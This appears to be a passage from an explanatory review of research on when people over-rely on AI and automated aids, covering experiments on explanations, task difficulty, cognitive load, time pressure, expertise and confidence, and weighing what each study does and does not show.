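The two experiments differed in the kind of difficulty and the kind of explanation they used. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but anyone who keeps going will find the one correct exit. A hard biography is as quick to read as an easy one, but rereading it may not settle whether the person is a professor or a psychologist.

If a highlighted path through a maze crosses no walls, that is nearly proof that the path is correct. People can check this without already knowing the way out, so the title *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* is too sweeping for tasks like this.

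Highlighted words are much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a biography mentions a clinic, a university and several published studies, and the AI answers "professor" and highlights "university" and "published". A reader who is already sure that the person is a surgeon can see that the AI gave those words too much weight, but a reader who can't decide between professor and psychologist learns only that the AI relied on words they had noticed too.

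In terms of the formula, the highlighted path reduces the effort of checking (c) and leaves people very likely to be right afterwards (q). Highlighted words on a hard biography do little to lower c or raise q. Someone who studies the words and is still unsure has no better option than the AI's answer, so q stays close to p and checking gains almost nothing. Even with a larger reward, the expected gain from checking would still be very small. The account therefore predicts that a bonus will reduce overreliance in mazes but not on ambiguous biographies. Neither experiment tested this prediction, as Zhang and colleagues paid everyone the same bonus of one penny for each correct answer.

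Both sets of results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help people rely on AI appropriately only when they make the AI's answer easy to verify. Whether an explanation helps a non-expert therefore depends on why the task is hard. Adding up a long list of expenses is tedious, but the total is much easier to check if the chatbot shows a subtotal for each month. A tenant who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable gains little from seeing which words in the clause influenced the answer. A link to the relevant law might help, if the tenant can understand it.

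Some evidence also counts against the idea that people knowingly choose a strategy. After the biography experiment, 91 participants answered questions about how much they had considered the AI's wrong suggestions. Their ratings hardly changed with difficulty, although their behaviour changed a lot. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues conclude that the influence was mostly unconscious. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow for unconscious weighing, so this result doesn't refute their account. But it does suggest that people's own reports are a poor guide to when they rely on AI.

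### Taking advice on hard questions

In Gino and Moore's *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (2007), a well-known study of advice from other people, participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph and saw another participant's estimate. According to the abstract of the 2006 working paper, people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, both when they received it automatically and when they had to ask for it.

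There are good reasons not to build on this result. Moore, the paper's co-author, wrote in November 2024 that a replication had failed to confirm it. In Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a page on where the paper's data came from, Moore also reported never having had the raw data and believed that Gino had collected and analysed it. Moore was "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims". Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of misconduct in Gino's research, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The failed replication is a stronger reason to doubt the result than the loss of tenure, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with the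 2007 data.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments using a task with a correct answer. As the task became harder, people relied more on an algorithm's advice, and its influence grew relative to other people's. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice and for participants' accuracy and skill with numbers.

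This shows greater reliance, but not necessarily overreliance. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time on both easy and hard questions, and a person working alone is right 95% of the time on easy ones and 50% on hard ones. That person should follow the algorithm more often on the hard questions. The maze and biography experiments are better evidence of overreliance because they measured how often people accepted wrong advice.

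How hard people think a task is may matter more than how complex it really is. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues cite research by Parkes in which perceived difficulty, not objective complexity, increased reliance on a decision aid. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They used an automated aid more when the researchers labelled a search as difficult, whether or not it was. When the searches labelled difficult also paid more, people tended to rely on themselves. The cost-benefit account can explain both results, because the label made people expect a search to take more effort and the higher pay gave them a reason to make that effort.

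Greater complexity doesn't always have an effect, though. In an experiment on prescribing medicines, covered in the next section, complexity made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice.

### Students who used less AI text on harder tasks

*The Role of Task Complexity in Reducing AI Plagiarism* (Toker and Akgun, 2024) found that students handed in less AI-generated text as their assignments became more complex. Welzel and Vincent cite this as evidence that demanding tasks can reduce reliance on AI, which seems to contradict most other research.

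Toker and Akgun randomly assigned 123 information systems students at a private university in Turkey to work with ChatGPT, Google search, an electronic textbook or no tools. Every student did three assignments about data privacy. In the first, they had to answer factual questions, such as what the EU's data protection law requires and what cookies are. In the second, they had to advise a company about the privacy of visitors to its website. In the third, they had to compare a realistic privacy notice with 14 legal requirements, find the gaps and suggest improvements. Students in all groups found the later assignments harder.

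Toker and Akgun used Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection program, to estimate how much of the work an AI wrote. The table shows the average estimates.

| Tool allowed | Factual questions | Advice to a company | Review of a privacy notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.9% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| Google search | 11.3% | 21.6% | 2.3% |
| Electronic textbook | 6.7% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

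The figures for the groups without ChatGPT are probably false alarms, since the researchers watched the students in a laboratory and excluded the five who used the wrong tool. In the Google group, these false alarms fell from 21.6% on the second assignment to 2.3% on the third. Roughly correcting for them by subtracting the Google group's figures from the ChatGPT group's leaves about 61%, 43% and 24%. The drop is still large, so detector errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

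The order of the assignments could explain some of the drop. Every student did them in the same order, and each assignment followed a 50-minute class that reviewed the material and showed how to do similar work. By the third assignment, students had attended three of these classes and practiced twice, so they may have needed ChatGPT less. Toker and Akgun would have had to vary the order to separate the effect of complexity from that of practice.

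Fear of being caught is a less convincing explanation for the change. The instructions for every assignment defined plagiarism and warned that using outside help without citing it was misconduct. This warning probably reduced copied text overall, but it was the same each time, so it can't by itself explain the fall between the second and third assignments. Marks could have contributed if the last assignment counted for more, but Toker and Akgun don't report whether or how the work was graded.

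The kind of task probably matters most. A student could paste the factual questions into ChatGPT and get back a complete set of answers. To review the privacy notice, the student had to apply a long list of requirements to a particular document. The students used ChatGPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now, and some said it was less useful for the more complex work. In the maze experiments, the AI was as accurate on hard mazes as on easy ones, but ChatGPT's output probably got worse as the assignments got harder, which gave students a good reason to use it less. Toker and Akgun acknowledge that newer models may handle such assignments better. Current chatbots can read an attached privacy notice and compare it with a list of rules, so a teacher who set the same assignment today could not count on a similar drop in use.

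The drop in AI text also doesn't show that students became more careful, because Toker and Akgun did not report whether the answers were right. A student might have accepted a mistaken claim by ChatGPT that the privacy notice was lawful, written it up in their own words and scored zero for AI text.

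## What do mental load and time pressure do to checking?

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that people check an automated aid less when they have too much to think about, though many researchers expect this. In a detailed experiment on prescribing medicines, medical students followed wrong alerts about as often in complicated cases as in simple ones. Students who missed errors also reported less mental load than students who caught them.

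*Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on limited working memory and attention. Checking uses some of the same attention as the rest of the work, so an overloaded person may skip it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly claims that doctors are least likely to catch a usually reliable system's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

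The rival explanation is that the decision to trust the AI comes first and lowers the load, because the person then has less to think about. A parent who prints a chatbot's flyer without reading it will probably say that making the flyer was easy. If this is right, low load can be a sign that someone has stopped checking, and high load a sign that they are still checking.

Some researchers argue that automation can leave people with so little to do that their attention drifts, which they call *underload*. The evidence is mixed. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with a higher workload were less accurate when they took over from a highly automated system, which is the opposite of what the underload theory predicts. An earlier study found no such effect.

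### Measuring load

Researchers usually measure load by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, people rate mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. Some researchers also take a physical measure. *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (2019), for example, combined this questionnaire with blink rates for 38 doctors using electronic patient records.

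A person's rating of mental load reflects both how much the task demands and how much effort they put in. If one tenant reads every clause of a lease and another skims the same lease, the one who skims may well give the lower rating. People's reports about their own thinking can also be misleading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which ChatGPT increased students' self-reported cognitive engagement, but those students did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods.

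To find out whether mental load reduces checking, researchers have to vary the load themselves and record how much people check. A survey might find that people who check less also report less load, but skipping the check may have reduced their load, or the task may have been so easy that they saw no need to check. The influence can also run both ways. *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) suggests a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use of generative AI weakens students' thinking habits and the weaker habits lead to more reliance.

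### Prescribing with unreliable alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every case included one medicine that the patient should not have, for example because the dose was harmful or it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

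In three of the cases, the system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. In the rest, students had no alerts and knew it. The researchers told them that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check with a drug reference built into the system. The reference took priority if it disagreed with an alert.

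Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts, such as symptoms or allergies. Complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts, so they had many more possible conflicts. In a third version, the researchers interrupted a simple case once to make the student work out a dose from three pieces of information. The table shows how many students made each error.

| Error and type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
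|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine: simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine: simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine: complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe medicine: simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out a safe medicine: simple, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Left out a safe medicine: complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

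Across all cases, the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine (an omission error) rose from 49.1% without alerts to 77.8% with wrong alerts. The share who left out the safe medicine (a commission error) rose from 7.4% to 64.3%. This is good evidence of automation bias because the cases without alerts show what students would have done alone.

Correct alerts also prevented many errors. If missing a dangerous medicine is as bad as leaving out a safe one, the students' results imply that alerts like these would have to be right in about two-thirds of cases to do more good than harm. In practice, one error is usually worse than the other, and a real system wouldn't always make both mistakes in the same case.

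Neither complexity nor interruptions had a reliable effect on automation bias. When alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine slightly less often in complex cases than in simple ones, but chance could explain the difference. Lyell and colleagues had expected complexity to increase automation bias. They point out that students without alerts missed about as many errors in simple cases as in complex ones, so the difference in complexity may have been too small to affect mistakes.

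*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that the students did find the complex cases significantly more demanding, citing a 2018 analysis of their mental load by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera. So a moderate increase in load didn't make them follow wrong alerts more often.

This is still a weak test of what happens when people are overloaded, because the students had no time limit and could take longer on harder cases. They spent a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex one. A junior doctor with a queue of patients can't always take twice as long. The interruptions were also mild, because the half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen when students returned.

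Mental load may matter more when checking depends on memory. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system for dangerous readings. People did worse when they saw raw numbers and had to remember the limits for four kinds of reading than when they saw gauges with the limits marked. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study could look up everything they needed.

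### Less checking, and less load

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera measured checking directly, using the system's record of when students opened the drug reference and for how long. They left out the interrupted cases. When the alerts were wrong, fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine than when there were no alerts. Students who didn't look it up were more likely to miss the error.

In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. The researchers assigned the alerts at random, so this is good evidence that alerts caused students to check less.

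The share of time spent on the reference also fell with complexity, from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Applied to the median times, these figures come to roughly 55 seconds in a simple case and 63 in a complex one. Students therefore spent about as long checking in total, but they had eight medicines to check instead of three, so the time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8. (This is only a rough estimate, because the percentages and the median times come from slightly different sets of cases.)

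This is the experiment's best evidence that overloaded people check less. But in complex cases, students were about as likely to look up the medicine that mattered as they were in simple cases, and they made about as many errors. They may have read more quickly without missing much, or looked up fewer of the harmless medicines.

Students often made mistakes even after opening the reference. Among those who looked up the dangerous medicine, 35% missed the error when they had no alerts and 46% missed it when the alerts were wrong. Of those who looked up the medicine in a false alarm, 45.9% still left it out, although the reference contradicted the alert. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Counting opened sources will therefore overstate how much people really check.

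The results on mental load favour the rival explanation. Students who missed the dangerous medicine reported less load than those who caught it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera conclude that the students who missed it put less mental effort into the task and used the alerts as a shortcut instead of checking.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign students to put in more or less effort. A student who notices that two drugs may interact has a new problem to solve, so finding an error could increase load. The pattern held only for missed errors. Students who wrongly left out a safe medicine reported about as much load as those who prescribed it, so low effort doesn't explain all of the automation bias.

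The participants were trainees who would soon be junior doctors. Only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. They knew much more about the task than many chatbot users know about theirs, but less than experienced doctors do. They also knew that the patients were invented.

Each alert was a short warning about one medicine, with an authoritative reference a click away, and none came from generative AI. A chatbot's answer can contain dozens of claims with no such reference, which makes it more work to check. The experiment shows that an aid can reduce checking even when checking is easy, but the error rates it measured don't apply to chatbots.

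### A review that links errors to load

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of earlier research. They found 890 papers from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40, six of them about health care. They included only experiments in which people could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was right. They then rated how complex each task was to check.

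Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even among people doing a single task, although the common view was that it occurs only when people do several at once. The single-task cases usually involved diagnosing a problem when the automation's answer was complex to check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to increase with cognitive load, and suggested reducing load to prevent it.

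This is weak evidence that load causes the errors. The tasks that were complex to check came from different experiments, with different people and aids, and these differences could have affected the results. Few of the experiments tested whether people made significantly more errors than a group working without the automation. That comparison matters because the medical students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines even when they worked without alerts. Rating how complex a task is to check also doesn't measure how much load anyone felt.

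The prescribing experiment is better evidence on this question because the same students did both simple and complex cases, although it compared only two levels of complexity on one task. The review's results can also be explained without overload. Under the cost-benefit account, people with attention to spare will still skip a check that takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

### ChatGPT and web search

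In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) studied mental load with a real chatbot. In the spring of 2023, they randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use either Google or ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The students had 20 minutes to find out whether a fictional friend should worry about the health risks of tiny mineral particles in sunscreen. They then wrote a recommendation with reasons, without looking at their sources. The researchers excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, so most participants were probably non-experts.

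Before writing, students filled in a seven-item questionnaire based on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes three kinds of load. *Intrinsic* load comes from the complexity of the material. *Extraneous* load comes from how the material is presented, for example when readers have to pick out the relevant parts of a cluttered web page. *Germane* load is the effort of understanding and connecting ideas, so a drop in it could mean that people learn less.

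The researchers scored the reasons by counting how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned. One point was that sprays are risky because people can inhale the particles, and another was that some mineral sunscreens don't contain them.

| Average score | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic load (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Extraneous load (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Germane load (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 |
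| Relevant points mentioned (0 to 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 |

Students with ChatGPT reported less mental load of every kind than students with Google, and gave fewer relevant reasons. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the tool probably caused both differences. The two groups' recommendations did not differ reliably. In the ChatGPT group, 28 of 44 students favoured the sunscreen, compared with 24 of 47 in the Google group.

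Stadler and colleagues also argue that students with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons because they had less germane load. Their analysis split the effect of the tool into a part that ran through germane load (0.15 on a standardised scale) and a direct part (0.19). Only the first part was statistically significant, so they describe this as full mediation, meaning that germane load accounts for the whole effect. But the direct part was larger, and with 91 students, a real direct effect could easily have missed significance.

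The questionnaire may not separate the three kinds of load well either. Students who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. The paper's sample item for germane load is about how difficult it was to connect the main points, which seems to measure difficulty more than useful effort.

This experiment supports the idea that people feel less load when a tool does more of the work. It cannot show whether they checked less, because Stadler and colleagues did not examine the search logs or record whether ChatGPT's output contained anything false. A student who gave one sound reason scored lower than one who gave three, even if both gave Paul good advice, and one reason may have been enough for a quick answer to a friend. The students with ChatGPT may also have finished early and had to wait out the rest of the 20 minutes.

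A larger set of experiments found a similar pattern without that time requirement. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people and report that people develop shallower knowledge from an AI's summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. People could use either tool for as long as they liked, according to Melumad's article *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Those who used AI then put less effort into writing advice, and their advice was shorter and less factual.

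In one of the experiments, 1,501 readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used rated the AI-based advice as less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025). These ratings are better evidence of a loss in quality than a count of points, but they concern what people learned and wrote and don't show how often people accepted a false claim.

### Waiting for the AI

Time pressure could reduce checking in the same way as load, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a 30-second limit mainly stopped people from finding the right answer after they had rejected a wrong one. *To Use or Not to Use* (Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) studied the related choice of whether to use an AI tool at all when the aim is to finish quickly.

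Their 508 online participants coloured in pictures on a grid of 225 squares, each with a number showing which of four colours it needed. They could do this by hand or use a tool that filled in the whole grid after a wait and got some squares wrong. The tool was a simulation, so the researchers could set the wait anywhere from 0 to 210 seconds and the share of wrong squares from 0% to 75%. People had to correct every mistake before they could finish.

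Each person did one picture by hand and one with the tool, and knew the tool's wait and error rate. They then gave the longest wait they would accept at that error rate, and the highest error rate they would accept with that wait. Qiao and colleagues compared these answers with the point at which the tool would stop saving that person time:

longest worthwhile wait = time by hand − time to fix the tool's mistakes

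One participant took 180 seconds to do a grid by hand and 50 seconds to fix one with 35% of its squares wrong. Any wait under 130 seconds would therefore have saved time, but this participant was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

Qiao and colleagues call this kind of mistake *impatience*. It was most common with moderately good tools, such as those that took 25 to 100 seconds and got 5% to 15% of squares wrong. People generally chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or slow and inaccurate. They used it too often when it was only fast or only accurate, for example by waiting two minutes or more for a nearly perfect result, or by using an instant tool that got most squares wrong.

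Here, "overreliance" means losing time by using the tool. Participants couldn't accept a wrong output, because the picture wasn't finished until every square was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people in a hurry let mistakes through. It found that people misjudge whether a tool will save them time even when they know its speed and error rate, which chatbot users rarely know.

Both kinds of mistake may come from being bad at estimating time. When the tool got 75% of squares wrong, it was no better than colouring at random, so the longest worthwhile wait was very short and a poor guess was likely to be too long. When the tool was accurate, a much longer wait was worthwhile, which left more room to guess too low. People who estimated time poorly would therefore look overreliant when the tool was inaccurate and impatient when it was accurate.

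The results also depended on which question people were asked. With waits under 30 seconds, people seemed to overuse very inaccurate tools when asked how long they would wait, but underuse them when asked how many errors they would accept.

Two-thirds of participants said they estimated how long each method would take, and about 39% mentioned a gut feeling about what was tolerable. Those who made estimates did little better than those who didn't. About 27% mentioned enjoyment or effort, although the instructions stressed speed. One wrote that "half full is easier than starting from scratch". For someone who feels that way, using a tool that adds 20 seconds but makes the work less tiring may be sensible, even though Qiao and colleagues count it as overreliance.

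## Do people rely on AI more when the decision is unfamiliar to them?

People with little experience of a task generally follow an AI's wrong advice more often than experienced people do, and people who feel unsure of themselves are more likely to ask an AI for help. Some of this reliance is sensible, because an AI is often better at a task than a novice. It is less clear why novices follow wrong advice more often. They may be unable to recognise an error, or they may suspect one and trust the AI over themselves.

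### Missing an error and doubting one's own judgement

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two tenants, Carla and Dev, that their landlord can keep the whole deposit because of a carpet stain. Carla doesn't know the law, so nothing in the answer looks wrong to her. Dev correctly thought the landlord could charge only for cleaning, but he assumes the chatbot knows better, so he accepts the error too. Carla needs to learn some law or find someone who knows it, while Dev mostly needs a reason to take his own view seriously. An explanation from the chatbot may not help Carla much, since highlighted words did little for people who couldn't judge a hard biography.

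In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, q is the chance of being right after checking. Carla's q is low, while Dev's is much higher, but he underestimates it and skips a check that would have been worth making.

Researchers can help separate lack of knowledge from self-doubt by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one didn't lack the answer, but they didn't necessarily doubt themselves either, because the AI may have given a persuasive argument whose flaw they couldn't find. A stronger test would change people's confidence without changing their skill, for example by telling a random half that they had done well in a practice round. If that half then accepted fewer wrong answers, self-doubt must cause some overreliance. The main studies instead compare people who already differ in experience or confidence. Skilled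 people tend to be more confident, so these comparisons can't fully separate the two causes.

### Radiologists with different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

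| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong AI suggestions but did not eliminate it. Most of the benefit was in the most experienced group, and moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital could not tell from those cases alone which of its radiologists could catch an error.

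The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mammograms each group would have misread alone. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, that difficulty caused some of the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

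A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. The figures below are for scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Readers | Rated normal without AI | Rated normal with AI's false alarm |
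|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal just as often as the very experienced ones did. This suggests that they could read the scans well enough but deferred to the AI. However, some of the false alarms marked harmless variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. An inexperienced reader could have overlooked the widening at first, then been unable to tell it from an aneurysm once the AI pointed it out. That reader would have lacked skill as well as confidence. Each group also had very few readers, so one unusually trusting person could have changed the results a lot.

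The best evidence that people defer to AI even when they have identified a finding correctly comes from radiology trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees gave each breast image a BI-RADS category and separately recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed their recommendation to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. They combined a wrong category with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

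These trainees had read the image correctly, so failing to see the error can't be the whole explanation. They may have doubted themselves. If the AI overstated the risk, they may also have thought it safer to order an extra test than to ignore the estimate. In about four out of five of these cases, the trainees did not follow the wrong estimate.

### From junior doctors to laypeople

Studies like these can show whether people with more training in a field are less affected by wrong advice, but not how far a layperson would follow it, because even an inexperienced radiologist is a doctor who knows how to read the scale. Researchers also can't randomly assign experience, so senior radiologists may differ from junior ones in other ways, such as confidence or age, or because less able colleagues have left the field.

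Experts also give up more than non-experts when they accept an AI's answer without checking it. A radiologist who does this loses the benefit of their own reading of a mammogram, whereas a parent who knows nothing about mammograms would otherwise be guessing on their own. The parent could still do better by asking a doctor, so whether they rely too much on the AI depends partly on what help they can get.

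Experts can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have stuck to their own diagnoses when GPT-4 had a better one, or may not have asked it the right questions.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

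*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks, such as writing legal letters or summarising meetings, and reported thinking critically about 555 of them (59%). For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

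People reported less critical thinking when they were confident in the AI and more when they were confident in themselves. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task. The table uses Lee and colleagues' estimates to show how that chance would differ if one of the ratings were a point higher.

| Rating that is one point higher | Chance of reporting critical thinking |
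|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | about 43% |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | about 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | about 67% |

Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in AI were not reliably related to critical thinking once these ratings were included. People's views of AI at a particular task may therefore matter more than their views of AI in general.

In their written comments, some participants doubted their ability to check grammar or write a legal letter, so they accepted the AI's version by default. Of the 319 participants, 58 mentioned obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. One wrote that with unfamiliar topics, "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer". Another 72 had trouble improving the output even when they knew it had a problem. One of them, whose colleagues had complained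 about a document ChatGPT helped write, didn't know how to improve it.

These results are correlations based on what people said about their own thinking. Someone who copied an answer without thinking may not remember doing so, and someone who only reworded a prompt may have counted that as critical thinking. High confidence in the AI might also be a sign that the task was easy, which would be a good reason not to think much about it. 55 participants said they skipped critical thinking because a task was trivial. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the outputs were right, so they can't say how often people accepted errors.

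In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured both what people did and how confident they felt. In their first experiment, 200 people planned four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then ask for advice that ChatGPT had written in advance. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

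People asked for advice on 81% of the events. Compared with people of average confidence, those one standard deviation more confident in their own planning had about a fifth of the odds of asking, while those one standard deviation more confident in AI had about five times the odds. Confidence made much less difference to how closely people followed the advice once they had it. An extra standard deviation of self-confidence was associated with a drop of only 0.03 in textual similarity, measured from 0 to 1, and more than half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8. This suggests that self-confident people readily plan without AI, but copy its advice almost as much as anyone else once they ask for it.

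Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from the advice. The step appeared in 30.5% of plans by people who hadn't asked for advice and 15.2% of plans by people who had. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may already have been worse at planning.

The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to receive advice or not on two of the events. This time the advice left out three steps. People with advice included 17.9% of those steps, compared with 24.7% for people without it. The advice therefore caused people to leave out some steps they would otherwise have thought of, which is an omission error. The effect was modest, and most people missed these steps either way.

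Plans made with the advice also covered more of the steps in a model answer overall, 55.5% compared with 43.5% without it. ChatGPT scored the plans and may have favoured those that followed its own text. But if the scores are roughly right, accepting the advice was reasonable for most people, though adding a few minutes of their own thought would have been better.

In the second experiment, people who were more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps, both with and without advice. Their confidence probably reflected some real skill at planning, so a link between confidence and reliance can't show that self-doubt causes people to accept errors. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned the advice, but they did not change anyone's confidence beforehand.

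They also conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but their estimates support this only for people who began unsure of themselves. Those people ended up slightly more confident than similar people without advice, while people who began confident ended up slightly less so. Average self-confidence did not change, though average confidence in the AI rose. None of these effects carried over reliably to the next event, which everyone planned without help.

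### How well people judge their own results

If people using AI could tell how well they were doing, they would know when to check more carefully. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested whether they can, using 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test that require no knowledge of law. In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) at least once on every problem. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 problems right but had got 13.0.

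Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents the research as evidence that AI causes this overconfidence. The second study gives little support for that claim. It had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and offered a small bonus for accurate estimates of their own performance.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
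| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points. They were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from the same person, the chance that the person was more confident in the right one averaged 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

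The first study also shows where the overestimate may come from. Afterwards, participants guessed that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 problems right on its own and that they would have got 11.6 right without it. In fact, ChatGPT averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, and people in an earlier study without AI averaged 9.5. Participants were right that ChatGPT was better than they were, but they overestimated how good it was.

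The participants estimated the AI's chance of being right (p in the formula) at about 89%, but it was 68%, and this error made checking look much less useful than it was. Even so, they would have done slightly better on average by copying every answer, because ChatGPT alone scored 0.7 points more than they did with its help. More self-confidence would have helped them little unless they also became better at spotting ChatGPT's mistakes.

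*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers another reason why novices might misjudge their work. With AI, a novice can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's, without the faults that would usually serve as a warning. This is plausible for essays and flyers, but Fernandes and colleagues' experiments don't test it well, because choosing one of five options doesn't produce a polished piece of work.

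People may also fail to notice how much an AI has influenced them. In Ren's *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students answered 24 questions about reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. They gave an initial answer, and most then discussed the question with ChatGPT before giving a final one. ChatGPT was correct about two-thirds of the time. The 114 students who used it without being prompted to reflect gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 62.4% of the questions it got wrong, though some of them would have made the same mistakes alone.

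Ren also compared how much students thought ChatGPT had influenced them with how often their answers matched its answers, and concluded that students who weren't asked to reflect tended to underestimate its influence. But the students rated the influence from 1 to 7, and Ren converted both measures to standard scores to compare them. Standard scores can show that one group underestimated the influence more than another, but not that either group underestimated it overall.

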